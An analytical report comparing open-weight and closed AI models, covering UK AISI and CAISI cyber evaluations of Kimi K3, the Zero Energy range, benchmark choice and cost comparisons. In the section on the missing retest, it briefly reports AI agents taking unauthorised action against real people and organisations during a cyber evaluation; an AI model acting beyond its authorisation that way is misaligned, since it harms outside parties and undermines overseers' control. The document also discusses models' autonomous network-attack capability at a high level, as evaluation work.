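*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) appeared on 23 July, a week after Moonshot AI released the model. Moonshot had promised to publish the weights by 27 July, so UK AISI and CAISI tested K3 before anyone could download it. They ran only some of their cyber tests because of how K3 was hosted, and they called the results preliminary.

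One test was ExploitBench, a public benchmark from Carnegie Mellon University that CAISI had also used on GLM-5.2. It contains 41 Chrome flaws discovered since 2023 and gives credit for partial progress. TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack* explains that the benchmark grades 16 capabilities, from reaching the vulnerable code to the most severe outcome, running any code the attacker chooses. The other test was "The Last Ones", with the same limit of 100 million tokens.

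| Measure | GLM-5.2 | Kimi K3 | Leading US models |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench score | 24% | 32% | 76% |
| Flaws on which the model reached the most severe outcome | 0 of 41 | 0 of 41 | 20 of 41 (average) |
| Average step reached on "The Last Ones" | 11 of 32 | 17 of 32 | 28.5 of 32 |

The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports the 76% and GLM-5.2's zero from the assessment's charts. Because of the partial credit, K3 could score 32% without producing a complete attack. That score alone suggests K3 is a little under half as capable as the leading models, but the gap in complete attacks is wider, since the leading models managed about half of them and K3 none. Zero successes in 41 tasks make it unlikely that K3's true success rate on such flaws was above about 7%.

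K3 completed the whole attack on the range in one of its ten runs. The two bodies concluded that it can attack small, weakly defended company networks on its own if someone directs it to and gives it initial access. One success in ten runs shows that K3 can complete the attack but gives only a rough idea of how often, because the true rate could be anywhere from under 1% to about 45%. The successful run also raises the average number of steps completed. If K3 averaged 17 steps over ten runs and completed all 32 in one, it averaged about 15 in the other nine.

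The range is also easier than most real targets in some respects. It has a planted route, no defenders, and no penalty for actions that would set off an alarm. These conditions apply equally to open-weight and closed models, so they weaken conclusions about real attacks more than conclusions about the gap.

The assessment does not name the leading US models or say how many went into the averages, as Shen (2026) also points out in *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*. The size of the gap depends on which models are in that group. GLM-5.2 trailed the best closed model on ExploitBench by 36 points in CAISI's own July assessment, but trailed the unnamed group by 52 points, most likely because that group included newer closed models.

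CAISI also added K3 to its chart of cyber capability over time. It normally calculates a model's score from several benchmarks, but for K3 it had only ExploitBench, so it gave the score a wider margin of error. The wider margin can account for the small number of tasks, but less clearly for their narrow subject, because a model that is weak at attacking browsers may be strong at other cyber tasks. K3's position on the chart is therefore less certain than any other model's.

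### How far behind was K3?

UK AISI and CAISI found K3 "significantly below" the most recent frontier models. This is compatible with the July study's finding that open-weight models lag by 4 to 7 months, because closed models had improved quickly since April, and a model several months behind would therefore score much lower than the newest ones. The joint assessment compared scores on a single date and did not state a lag in months.

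K3's lag on this range was probably between three and eight months. K3 got further than GLM-5.2, and therefore further than Opus 4.5, which was eight months older than K3. In May, UK AISI reported that GPT-5.5 had completed "The Last Ones" in three of ten attempts and a newer version of Mythos Preview in six. K3 completed it only once, fewer times than either of these April models, although the difference from GPT-5.5 could easily be chance. The three-to-eight-month estimate is too wide to show whether open-weight models were still catching up.

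The lag is shorter, about three months, if it is measured only by when each side first completed the range. Mythos Preview was the first model to do so, in April, and K3 followed in July. But first completions depend partly on luck, especially over ten runs, and don't measure reliability. By July the best closed models were completing the range in six or seven runs out of ten.

K3 beat GLM-5.2, released only a month earlier, by 8 points on ExploitBench and six steps on the range. The two models come from different companies, so the difference is weak evidence of how fast either company is progressing. But the best open-weight result can change within weeks, as it did here, and the July study's figure of 4 to 7 months applies to the models available when UK AISI ran its tests.

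The Decoder suggests that K3 might do worse on cyber tasks than on general benchmarks because of distillation, which means training a model on another model's answers. Michael Kratsios, a White House science adviser, has accused Moonshot of distilling Anthropic's Fable. Anthropic's filters block advanced hacking requests, so Fable's answers would contain few good examples of that work. K3 could then have picked up general skills without the cyber skills.

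The test results don't establish this. They would look the same if Moonshot had put less effort into cyber training, and Chinese models already trailed badly on cyber tests in September 2025. CAISI also found that GLM-5.2 lagged less on cyber tasks than overall, which is evidence against the explanation for Chinese models in general. It could still hold for K3 alone, but showing that would require evidence about how Moonshot trained the model.

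### The missing retest

In its July study, UK AISI said it intended to test K3 "on this same basis" once the weights were public. That would have meant running the 70 narrow tasks, which provided the most data in the study and the only clear sign of the gap narrowing. UK AISI and CAISI updated their joint assessment on 12 August, but it still contained only the selected tests.

As of late November 2026, UK AISI's blog listed no retest of K3 and no cyber evaluation of a later open-weight model. Its one recent post on open-weight models, from October, was about protein models. The blog gives no reason for the delay. In the meantime, AI agents took unauthorised action against real people and organisations during a routine cyber evaluation, and UK AISI then changed the security of its test systems. It is not known whether this delayed the work on K3.

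As a result, UK AISI's public evidence on open-weight models ends with K3 in July. It does not cover August to November, when open-weight models would have matched the April models if they lagged by 4 to 7 months.

### Zero Energy, December 2026

By July, the leading closed models were completing an average of 28.5 of the 32 steps in "The Last Ones", which left little room to measure further progress. UK AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), dated 1 December, reports results on a much harder range.

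Zero Energy simulates the network of a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI’s hardened cyber range* reports that UK AISI built it with the security company SpecterOps and that the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) helped review the design. The network has separate corporate, management and research areas, and its machines have automated protection. The model has to gain administrative control of the research area. Unlike "The Last Ones", Zero Energy has no planted route, so the model must find weaknesses the designers did not intend.

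UK AISI tested three closed models, all from OpenAI. In *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*, Mathur reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that it finished. An unrelated fault ended GPT-6 Astra's twelfth run early. GPT-5.6 Sol, the best model on "The Last Ones" in the July study, never succeeded. The median time was 15.4 hours for GPT-6.2 Astra and 42.6 hours for GPT-6 Astra.

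Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that the test's builders spent five months on it and predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it. The result is consistent with OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, which describes a significant increase in cyber capability over GPT-5.6 Sol. One of the two conditions for Critical, OpenAI's highest level of cyber risk, is that a model can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets when given only a high-level goal. Zero Energy comes close to testing that condition.

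However, a mistake in the set-up made the range easier than UK AISI had intended. The models began with more access to internal systems than planned, although they had no login details. The network also had no security staff to respond to an attack, and UK AISI had turned off some of the protections built into Windows for technical reasons. Peter Haigh, the NCSC's deputy chief technology officer, cautioned that the results do not prove AI can reliably break into any well-defended organisation, or that a model could evade a capable security team. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI’s Offensive Capabilities* reports that he also said the simulated network may still be more secure than many real ones.

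UK AISI reported no attempt at Zero Energy by an open-weight model. It said it expected to test models from other laboratories, but did not say whether these would include open-weight ones. Testing one on Zero Energy might reveal little about the size of the gap. GPT-5.6 Sol was far ahead of GLM-5.2 on "The Last Ones" and still failed Zero Energy every time, so a model at K3's level would almost certainly score zero too, even though the two models differ widely in ability. A range of intermediate difficulty would separate the two better. UK AISI says it has built a series of harder ranges since April, but has not published open-weight results on any of them.

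The NCSC has already used the lag to estimate when open-weight models will reach Astra's level. According to Help Net Security, Haigh wrote that UK AISI's reporting suggests a lag of 4 to 6 months, so open models with comparable cyber capabilities will probably arrive during 2027. His range is slightly narrower than the July study's 4 to 7 months, so he may have had newer or unpublished results. A lag of 4 to 6 months from GPT-6 Astra's release in September 2026 would end in early 2027, so "during 2027" allows for a longer delay.

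That room may be necessary because the forecast assumes that open-weight developers will reproduce a sudden advance as quickly as they matched the steadier progress before February 2026. UK AISI declined to make that assumption in July. Developers would have to reproduce two such advances, the one in April and the one with Astra. By late November, neither government body had published a test in which an open-weight model matched even the April models.

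## Which models are compared, and at what cost

In May 2026, CAISI wrote that DeepSeek V4 Pro lags "behind the frontier" by about 8 months. The supporting chart compares the best American models with the best Chinese ones. *Latest open artifacts (#21)* (Brand and Lambert, 2026), a newsletter article critical of the evaluation, summarises the result differently, as open models lagging behind the American frontier. The difference mattered little that May, because the leading Chinese models CAISI had tested were open-weight and the leading American ones were closed, but at other times the two comparisons give different answers.

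### Country or openness

CAISI counts a model as frontier if it scores higher than every earlier model from developers in the same country, whether the models are open-weight or closed. UK AISI instead groups models by whether their weights are public, regardless of the developer's country.

The split between Chinese and American models overlaps with the split between open and closed ones. *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (2025), a study of how bond yields moved around model releases, notes that Chinese laboratories are more likely than American ones to release open models, and that open models tend to be further from the frontier. An apparent difference between Chinese and American models could therefore be a difference between open and closed ones, or the reverse.

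The next table shows how four kinds of release would affect each gap, assuming the new model is better than every earlier Chinese or open-weight model but worse than the best closed American one.

| New model | CAISI's gap (US to PRC) | UK AISI's gap (closed to open-weight) |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese, open-weight | Narrows | Narrows |
| American, open-weight | No change | Narrows |
| European, open-weight | No change | Narrows |
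| Chinese, closed | Narrows | No change |

CAISI's December 2025 results include an American open-weight model, OpenAI's gpt-oss, so the gap between closed and open-weight models can be separated from the gap between American and Chinese ones. On the Cybench hacking puzzles, the best American model led the best Chinese one by 33.5 points, but it led gpt-oss, the best open-weight model, by only 24. On the software engineering benchmark SWE-bench Verified, the best closed American model led gpt-oss by 24 points and DeepSeek V3.1 by 12. Openness therefore went with a larger difference than country did on that benchmark, although gpt-oss was the only American open-weight model in the comparison.

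CAISI's chart excludes European models. *Unconstrained CTI-REALM with Open-Weights* (2026) reports tests of defensive cyber work, such as writing rules that detect an attack. On one stage, Mistral-Large-4, an open-weight model from the French company Mistral, earned a perfect score, as did V4 Pro and two of OpenAI's models. If a European model became the best open-weight model, the gap UK AISI measures would narrow, but CAISI's would not.

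The evaluations so far include no Chinese model that stayed closed. The nearest case is Kimi K3, which was available only through Moonshot's service for its first days in July 2026. A closed Chinese model would be harder for CAISI to test, because CAISI could not host it and would depend on the developer's service.

Researchers can partly separate the effects of country and openness by choosing models that vary in both. *How much of a measured AI preference is the model* (2026), a study of the preferences that models express, used three closed Western models, two open Western ones and three open Chinese ones, but no closed Chinese model. This selection allows comparisons between open and closed Western models, and between Western and Chinese open models. Neither government body has published a capability comparison designed this way.

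Forecasts also need to distinguish the US–PRC gap from the closed–open gap. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, from late November 2026, starts from a Mozilla estimate that open-weight models were three to six months behind. It then argues that Chinese models could fall as much as nine months behind because of tighter export controls and stronger defences against distillation. Export controls on China do not hold back American or European developers of open-weight models, so the US–PRC gap could widen while the closed–open gap stayed the same.

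### Which closed models set the standard

CAISI's May chart covered only "publicly released" models. The July chart's caption had no such restriction, and the results table included Anthropic's Mythos Preview, which was available only to selected users. Adding a restricted closed model can widen the score gap or leave it unchanged, but cannot narrow it. On ExploitBench, GLM-5.2 trailed Mythos Preview by 36 points and GPT-5.5, the next-best model, by only 19. On CTF-Archive-Diamond, adding Mythos Preview did not change the gap because GPT-5.5 scored higher.

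A lag in months depends less on which closed models are compared if the tester measures it by matching the open-weight model to an earlier closed model of similar capability. CAISI matched GLM-5.2's cyber skills to those of Opus 4.6, from February 2026, and adding a stronger model to the comparison does not change that date. A restricted model would lengthen the lag only if it had reached GLM-5.2's level before any public model did.

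UK AISI and CAISI instead compared Kimi K3 with the average of their unnamed group of leading American models. An average cannot be higher than the best result in the group, so K3's gap to the best model was at least as large as the reported gap. On the simulated network "The Last Ones", K3 was 11.5 steps behind the average. Adding a weaker American model to the group would have reduced that figure. An average also has no release date, so it cannot be used to state a lag in months.

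*Unconstrained CTI-REALM with Open-Weights* shows how much the measured gap can depend on whether typical or best models are compared. On writing a detection query, the median open-weight model scored 0.57 and the median closed model 0.71, but the best open-weight model scored 0.75 and the best closed model 0.78. On another stage, the closed models had the higher median and an open-weight model had the highest score. According to the study, differences this small between the best models are not enough to rank them. Medians describe typical models, but the best open-weight model matters more for misuse risk, since an attacker can choose which model to download.

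Developers also choose which models to compare theirs with. According to the Council on Foreign Relations, DeepSeek describes V4's reasoning and agent skills in its technical paper as comparable to those of GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.0 Pro and Opus 4.5, and says V4 trails the frontier by about 3 to 6 months. CAISI's 8-month estimate is closer to the lag DeepSeek acknowledges than to the two-month lag CAISI inferred from DeepSeek's benchmark scores.

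### Strong models left out

In *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) call the choice of a single best closed model and a single best open model "subjective". They tested both candidates when experts disagreed about which model was best. UK AISI likewise tested two open-weight candidates.

Testers overstate the gap if they leave out the best open-weight model and understate it if they leave out the best closed one. CAISI described V4 Pro as the most capable Chinese model "evaluated by CAISI to date", so a model it hadn't tested could have been better. Candidates included Xiaomi's MiMo-V2.5-Pro, Kimi K2.6 and GLM-5.1, all from about the same time. Brand and Lambert describe MiMo-V2.5-Pro as about as good as the other two, and say that V4 Pro seemed to underdeliver for its size. CAISI's May results table has no scores for these three models. If one of them was better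 than V4 Pro on CAISI's tests, the 8-month figure overstated China's lag.

New releases quickly make any selection of models out of date. Tom's Hardware (2025) noted that CAISI's first DeepSeek evaluation left out V3.2, released the same week. Tom's Hardware also reported that Claude Fable 5.2 and Kimi K3.1 Pro were the leading American and Chinese models on Artificial Analysis's index in late November 2026. Neither government body had published a comparison of the two.

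### Which release date counts

Moonshot released K3 through its own service on 16 July 2026 and promised to release the weights by 27 July. Counting from the service release makes K3's lag up to 11 days shorter, which is about 9% of a four-month lag. The service release date suits CAISI's comparison because it shows when a Chinese developer had a working model. For UK AISI's comparison, the weight release date is more suitable because people couldn't run K3 outside Moonshot's control until then.

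Months can pass between the end of a model's training and its release. Cloutier and colleagues report that OpenAI released GPT-4 218 days after finishing its training. They also calculate a delay of 114 days between the end of Mythos's training and the public release of Fable 5, assuming that Anthropic finished training Mythos in mid-February 2026. If closed developers wait longer than open-weight developers to release their models, the lag between release dates understates how far ahead the closed developers are internally. Cloutier and colleagues reply that such delays are not new, which is a reason to doubt that longer safety testing explains the recent narrowing of the gap. The delays could still shorten the measured lag at any one time.

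A release date also doesn't show when anyone starts using a model. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026) models the drawbacks and benefits of releasing weights. It separates the lag between release dates from the time attackers and defenders need to switch models, and from the actual use of an attack or a defence. A four-month lag could therefore give defenders more than four months before attacks begin if attackers are slow to switch. It could also give defenders less useful time if they are slow to adopt the closed models.

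### How CAISI compared costs

CAISI's two cost comparisons had opposite results. In September 2025, NIST announced that an American model cost 35% less on average than DeepSeek V3.1 for similar performance across 13 benchmarks. Axios' *AI standards institute sounds alarm over DeepSeek* (2025) identifies the American model as GPT-5 mini. In May 2026, CAISI found DeepSeek V4 Pro more cost-efficient than GPT-5.4 mini on 5 of 7 benchmarks. Across the seven, V4 Pro ranged from 53% cheaper to 41% more expensive.

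For the 2026 comparison, CAISI first removed every American model that did significantly worse than V4 Pro on public benchmarks or cost significantly more per token. Only GPT-5.4 mini was left. CAISI then used the developers' list prices to compare the cost of running the two models on the tasks that both solved. It left out PortBench because CAISI's method could not yet handle partial credit, and ARC-AGI-2 because of technical problems in GPT-5.4 mini's run.

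| Price per million tokens | DeepSeek V4 Pro | GPT-5.4 mini |
|---|---|---|
| New input | $1.74 | $0.75 |
| Input stored from an earlier request | $0.0145 | $0.075 |
| Output | $3.48 | $4.50 |

V4 Pro costs more than twice as much as GPT-5.4 mini for new input, but about a fifth as much for stored input and 23% less for output. Which model is cheaper therefore depends on the task. An agent sends its growing history back to the model at every step, so stored input makes up much of its token use. An exam question is short, so most of the cost comes from the output, including the model's reasoning. Longer answers can cancel out a lower price per token. If output were the only cost, V4 Pro would have to write about 1.8 times as many tokens as GPT-5.4 mini to be 41% more expensive.

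One objection to the filter is that by removing models with much higher token prices, CAISI also removed the comparisons in which V4 Pro might have looked cheapest. The result therefore depends on a single American model. CAISI also does not define "significantly", or say whether it excluded GPT-5, which it considered about as capable as V4 Pro, from the cost comparison because of price or performance. If the reason was price, a comparison with GPT-5 might have shown a larger saving.

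The filter suits a buyer who needs V4 Pro's level of performance and wants the cheapest American model that provides it. GPT-5.4 mini was a close match in capability, so beating it on cost is more impressive than beating an expensive model with abilities the buyer may not need. However, the filter could also have favoured V4 Pro. A model with a high token price may need so few tokens that it costs less per task, and CAISI would have removed such a model before measuring its cost per task. The comparison also gives little idea of how much cheaper open-weight models are than closed ones in general.

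Daily Security Review's *NIST Flags DeepSeek Adoption Over Security, Censorship and Cost Concerns* reports that in 2025 CAISI similarly paired V3.1 with a smaller American model to match performance, and acknowledged the limits of the comparison. The 2025 result is an average over 13 benchmarks, while the 2026 result is a range over seven, and both models in the pairing were different. Together the results suggest that DeepSeek's costs improved relative to those of OpenAI's small models, but not by how much. CAISI's July assessment of GLM-5.2 contains no cost comparison that could extend the series.

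### UK AISI's much larger savings

UK AISI compared the cost of each open-weight model with that of an older closed model of similar cyber ability. It reported the cost of a 100-million-token run on a cyber range and the average cost of tasks that both models solved on every attempt.

| Measure | Closed model | Open-weight model | Closed cost divided by open-weight cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Range run | Opus 4.6: about $85 | GLM-5.2: $46 | 1.8 |
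| Range run | Opus 4.5: about $85 | V4 Pro: $1.19 | 71 |
| Jointly solved task | Opus 4.6: $15.17 | GLM-5.2: $6.12 | 2.5 |
| Jointly solved task | Opus 4.5: $12.50 | V4 Pro: $0.28 | 45 |

V4 Pro's cost advantage is far larger here than in CAISI's results, partly because UK AISI compared it with a large, expensive model and CAISI with a small, cheap one. At the May prices, 100 million tokens of stored input would have cost $7.50 with GPT-5.4 mini. Even with new input and output added, a small closed model might have cost much less than Opus 4.5's $85, but UK AISI did not report whether one could match V4 Pro's cyber skills.

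V4 Pro completed fewer steps of the range than Sonnet 4.5, a weaker model than Opus 4.5, so the $85 and the $1.19 did not pay for the same progress. The comparison with GLM-5.2 is fairer, because GLM-5.2 got as far as Opus 4.5 for a little over half the cost.

### What the prices leave out

List prices can change faster than the models. At V4 Pro's May price, 100 million tokens would have cost at least $1.45, even if all of them had been stored input. UK AISI's July estimate was $1.19, so it must have used a lower price. Axios' *DeepSeek's new bargain model accelerates AI's race to zero* (2026) reports that OpenAI cut the price of GPT-5.6 Luna by 80% three weeks after its launch. A cut of that size reduces a closed model's price relative to its rivals to a fifth of what it was, without changing what the model can do.

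The open-weight prices are also not what the testers paid. CAISI hosted V4 Pro itself. UK AISI used providers other than DeepSeek and Z.ai, so it warns that real computing costs may differ. An organisation that hosts a model itself pays for its hardware even when the model is idle, so it could pay more per task than the list price suggests if it uses the model rarely, or less if it keeps the hardware busy.

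CAISI's comparison and UK AISI's per-task figures also count only tasks that both models solved. This avoids treating a quick failure as a saving, but it leaves out the money spent on failures. Suppose model A solves 80 of 100 tasks and spends $1 on each task, solved or not. Model B solves 40 of the same 80, spending $0.60 on each success and $2 on each failure. On the 40 tasks that both solve, B is 40% cheaper. But over all 100 tasks, A spends $100, or $1.25 per solved task, while B spends $144, or $3.60. The restriction also favours easier tasks. On CTF-Archive-Diamond, V4 Pro and GPT-5.4 mini each scored 32%, so the cost comparison covers at most about a third of the puzzles.

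A test by A Security, an Israeli company, used a measure closer to the second calculation. Infosecurity Magazine's *Chinese AI Models Top Vulnerability Discovery New Test* reports each model's cost per confirmed flaw found in purpose-built web applications. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash cost $0.81 per flaw, while the closed models cost between $9.54 and $31.85. GLM 5.3, also open-weight, cost $10.49, more than the cheapest closed model. These figures cover only part of A Security's system, and the company used official token prices for GLM 5.3 but its actual spending for the other models. This difference in pricing method could explain why GLM 5.3 cost slightly more than the cheapest closed model, but DeepSeek's advantage is probably too large to explain this way.

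## Public, held-out and developer-chosen benchmarks

The choice of tasks affects the measured lag as well as the measured cost. When DeepSeek released V4 Pro, it published scores on benchmarks it had chosen. Those scores implied a lag of about two months, while CAISI estimated eight months from its own suite.

DeepSeek does not seem to have inflated its scores. CAISI ran V4 Pro on the science benchmark GPQA-Diamond, hosting the model on cloud hardware, and reproduced the result DeepSeek had reported. V4 Pro's lag was also short on tests that DeepSeek did not run. *How far behind is open-source AI?*, a chart drawn from the Intelligence Index of the ranking company Artificial Analysis, puts V4 Pro 2.2 months behind, level with Anthropic's Sonnet 4.6. Most of the difference between the two-month and eight-month estimates therefore seems to come from the choice of benchmarks.

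One of CAISI's charts exaggerates the contrast by showing the benchmarks DeepSeek selected beside only those CAISI benchmarks on which V4 Pro trailed. The eight-month estimate does not have this flaw, because CAISI calculated it from the whole suite.

### Three benchmarks with large gaps

GPT-5.5 led V4 Pro by an average of 35 points on ARC-AGI-2, PortBench and CTF-Archive-Diamond, and by an average of 4 points on the other six benchmarks in CAISI's table. This split does not separate tests V4 Pro's developer could see from tests it could not, because CAISI counts only ARC-AGI-2 and PortBench as held-out. If CTF-Archive-Diamond is grouped with the public benchmarks, the average gap is about 34 points on the held-out tests and 9 on the public ones.

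Keeping PortBench's test programs secret prevents developers from training a model on them, but developers could still train a model to convert other programs from one language to another, because the type of task is known.

The ARC Prize Foundation keeps the semi-private set of its ARC-AGI-2 puzzles off the internet but sends it to commercial AI services to test their models. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis by the team that runs the WeirdML benchmark, points out that a closed model receives the puzzles through its own developer's service, while testers usually run an open model on somebody else's computers. Any leak would therefore favour the closed models and make the gap look larger than it is. CAISI hosted V4 Pro itself on cloud hardware instead of using DeepSeek's service, so DeepSeek never received the puzzles from CAISI. PortBench could have the same problem if a closed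 developer kept the tasks that passed through its service. CAISI calls both benchmarks uncontaminated, and there is no sign that any developer trained on them.

CTF-Archive-Diamond offers less protection against training-data contamination. Its challenges come from pwn.challenge, a platform developed by Arizona State University, so a model's training data could include the challenges or written solutions to them. If V4 Pro's did, its low score suggests that this helped it little.

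### A closed model with the same weakness

CAISI's table includes two other closed American models. We can check whether the split is peculiar to Chinese or open-weight models by repeating the calculation with each of them in place of V4 Pro. The next table leaves out ARC-AGI-2 because CAISI has no GPT-5.4 mini result for it.

| Model | Average gap to GPT-5.5 on PortBench and CTF-Archive-Diamond | Average gap to GPT-5.5 on the six other benchmarks |
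|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | 21.5 points | 4.7 points |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 38.0 points | 7.0 points |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 36.5 points | 4.0 points |

All three models trailed GPT-5.5 by much more on PortBench and CTF-Archive-Diamond than on the other benchmarks. GPT-5.4 mini, from the same company as GPT-5.5, shows almost the same pattern as V4 Pro, so something about the benchmarks must explain much of the difference.

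The comparison also shows no sign that held-out tasks put V4 Pro at a particular disadvantage. V4 Pro scored 3 points higher than GPT-5.4 mini on PortBench and an average of 3 points higher on the six other benchmarks. If memorised answers had raised V4 Pro's public scores but not GPT-5.4 mini's, V4 Pro's lead should have been smaller on PortBench. GPT-5.4 mini may also have benefited from seeing public tests, in which case contamination could still matter but would not be specific to open-weight models.

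On the six benchmarks alone, V4 Pro and Opus 4.6 looked about equal, with V4 Pro ahead by less than a point on average. But V4 Pro trailed by 15 points on PortBench and CTF-Archive-Diamond.

### Four explanations

Benchmarks can fail to separate strong models when their scores are close to the maximum. On the mathematics contest SMT 2025, GPT-5.5 solved 99% and V4 Pro 96%, a difference of about two problems out of 58. Yet GPT-5.5's odds of solving a problem were about 4 times V4 Pro's, nearly the same ratio as on PortBench, where it was 4.5. A difference of two problems this close to the maximum can't establish whether the models differed that much in mathematics or were nearly equal.

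The ceiling explains less on SWE-bench Verified and FrontierScience, where GPT-5.5 led by factors of only 1.5 and 1.3 and still failed about a fifth of the tasks. All four models CAISI tested scored between 72% and 79% on FrontierScience, and the small GPT-5.4 mini beat Opus 4.6. Scores can be this close when the unsolved questions are too hard for every model, or when open-ended answers are difficult to mark. OpenAI wrote FrontierScience, so any advantage from authorship probably helped GPT-5.5, but the gap was still only 5 points.

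Contamination would narrow the gap only if it helped V4 Pro more than GPT-5.5. Every developer can use public tests, and the three mathematics contests date from 2024 and 2025, before either model was released. The large gaps on two public hacking benchmarks, CTF-Archive-Diamond and ExploitBench, also count against contamination as a general explanation.

A direct test for contamination would compare each model's scores on old problems with its scores on new ones of the same kind and difficulty. If open-weight models lost more points than closed models on the new problems, contamination would be a likely cause. CAISI's table has no such pair of benchmarks, since even SWE-bench Verified and PortBench contain different kinds of tasks.

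Testing a model on fresh problems would not reveal whether its developer had trained it for that type of test. *Reading today's open-closed performance gap* (Lambert, 2026) describes a market in reinforcement-learning environments, where a model attempts tasks and is rewarded for success. The leading American laboratories pay very high prices for new environments, and other laboratories, often Chinese ones, buy them later at a steep discount. Lambert expects Chinese laboratories to keep up for now on any test for which someone can build such an environment. He also presumes that they focus slightly more on benchmarks than their American rivals do, because they want to appear close behind.

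On this account, open models should do well on familiar types of task, whether or not the questions are secret, and badly on unfamiliar types. This fits well with the results on ARC-AGI-2 and on WeirdML, a private set of unusual machine-learning problems, both of which Lambert names as tests where open models are far behind. The results on CTF-Archive-Diamond fit less well, since hacking competitions were a standard benchmark for AI models long before 2026. Lambert also warns against reading too much into the pattern. He considers the Chinese models strong and notes that they do unexpectedly well on many obscure benchmarks. Closed models can have the same problem. Google's Gemini 3 had excellent scores, but he says few people used it for the agent work that those scores implied it could do.

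The remaining explanation is distillation. A model trained on a closed model's answers might match it on common questions without learning to handle unusual ones. *The Middle Kingdom Moves* reports Anthropic's allegation that DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax used 24,000 fraudulent accounts for 16 million exchanges with Claude. OpenAI has made a similar accusation against DeepSeek. Both accusers compete with these companies. Even if the allegations are true, they don't establish how much the collected answers raised any score. Lambert thinks that people who focus on distillation underrate practice environments.

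Benchmark scores can hardly distinguish distillation from training for well-known tests, because both would raise scores on familiar tasks. To tell them apart, researchers would need to know what the models were trained on, or to train otherwise identical models with and without a closed model's answers. Of the four explanations, CAISI's results best support weak separation, because it also explains GPT-5.4 mini's results.

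### Private and public tests in months

Measuring the gap in months avoids some of the problems with percentage points. The WeirdML team used 17 benchmarks, eight private and nine public. For each benchmark, they set a series of score levels, usually 5 points apart, and counted the months between the first closed model and the first open model to reach each level. This produced about 110 measurements. The latest lag was roughly 8 to 10 months on the private benchmarks and 4 to 6 months on the public ones.

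A low ceiling can't easily explain this difference, because both sides had to reach the same level for a measurement to count. This makes the result better evidence than CAISI's table that open models have a particular advantage on public tests. The team suspects that developers of open models fail to remove all the test data from their training material, train for the tests, or do both, but it does not try to separate the two causes.

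A single independent tester ran every model under comparable conditions on only three of the nine public benchmarks. Several others rely heavily on developers' own scores. On Humanity's Last Exam, every open model counted as the first to reach a level had a self-reported score. If developers report their most flattering results, the lag on public tests could look short even without contamination.

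The lag measured on private tests may be longer than the real one, for two reasons. OpenAI funded FrontierMath, a private benchmark, and has access to most of its problems, which could give its models an advantage. Testers who want to keep their tasks secret also often run Chinese models through outside hosting companies, and a faulty installation can lower a model's score without anyone noticing. CAISI avoided this second problem by hosting V4 Pro itself and checking its GPQA-Diamond score.

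The public and private benchmarks also differ in subject. All three that the team classes as reasoning tests are private, so the longer lag on private tests could partly reflect weaker reasoning in open-weight models. The analysis agrees with CAISI in its main conclusion, and CAISI's estimate of eight months falls at the lower end of the analysis's range for private tests. But both evaluations used ARC-AGI-2, so the agreement is not fully independent.

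A large gap in points on a private test does not always mean a long lag. In the discussion below the analysis, a reader asked what an ARC-AGI-2 score of 40% or 52% would imply for V4 Pro. The reader estimated, and one of the analysts agreed, that V4 Pro would be about five months behind Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro at the highest levels it would reach, and eight or nine months behind at some lower ones. CAISI's score for V4 Pro, 46%, lies between those two scores. V4 Pro could trail GPT-5.5 by 33 points on these puzzles and still be only about five months behind at its best level, because closed models had improved so quickly.

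### Artificial Analysis changes its index

Artificial Analysis rebuilt its Intelligence Index in stages during 2026. In September, Artificial Analysis (2026) raised the weight of private, held-out material from 20% to 40% to make the index harder to game. It also removed GPQA-Diamond because the best models had nearly mastered it. A few days later it added another test with private tasks, and on 28 October it launched version 5, in which private tasks or answers make up about 60% of the weight.

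The current version, as Artificial Analysis describes it, has nine parts.

| Test | What the model does | Weight | Private tasks or answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| AA-Briefcase | Completes office projects from thousands of files | 15% | Yes |
| FrontierCode 2.0 | Changes open-source software | 15% | Yes |
| AA-Omniscience | Recalls facts without inventing answers | 15% | Yes |
| CritPt v2, hard subset | Solves scientific problems | 10% | Yes |
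| AutomationBench-AA | Carries out work across several business applications | 5% | Yes |
| Terminal-Bench-Science | Does scientific work through a command line | 15% | No |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | Does other work through a command line | 10% | No |
| HLE-Diamond | Answers difficult academic questions | 10% | No |
| GDP.pdf | Answers questions about long documents | 5% | No |

According to IT之家's *Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index v5 基准上线* (2026), a Chinese news report on the launch, the gap between the best closed model and the best open model grew from 3 points to 12. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 58 and Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 46. Moonshot had not yet released K3.1 Pro's weights but had promised to do so by 4 November. The best models with weights already available to download, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and GLM-5.3, both scored 32, which is 26 points below Claude Opus 5.5.

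The published results don't fully support IT之家's conclusion that the new index removed points developers had gained by optimising for public questions, because K3.1 Pro's widest gaps were on two of the public tests. On HLE-Diamond it scored 37% and Opus 5.5 scored 68%. On Terminal-Bench-Science it scored 34% and the leader, GPT-6 Astra, scored 63%. HLE-Diamond alone accounts for about 3 of the 12 points between K3.1 Pro and Opus 5.5, and Terminal-Bench-Science could account for up to 4 more.

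Some open models also did well on private tasks. FrontierCode 2.0 requires code to run correctly and meet the standards of the software's maintainers. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scored 28% on it, ahead of Google's Gemini 4 Argon at 25.7%, though Opus 5.5 came first.

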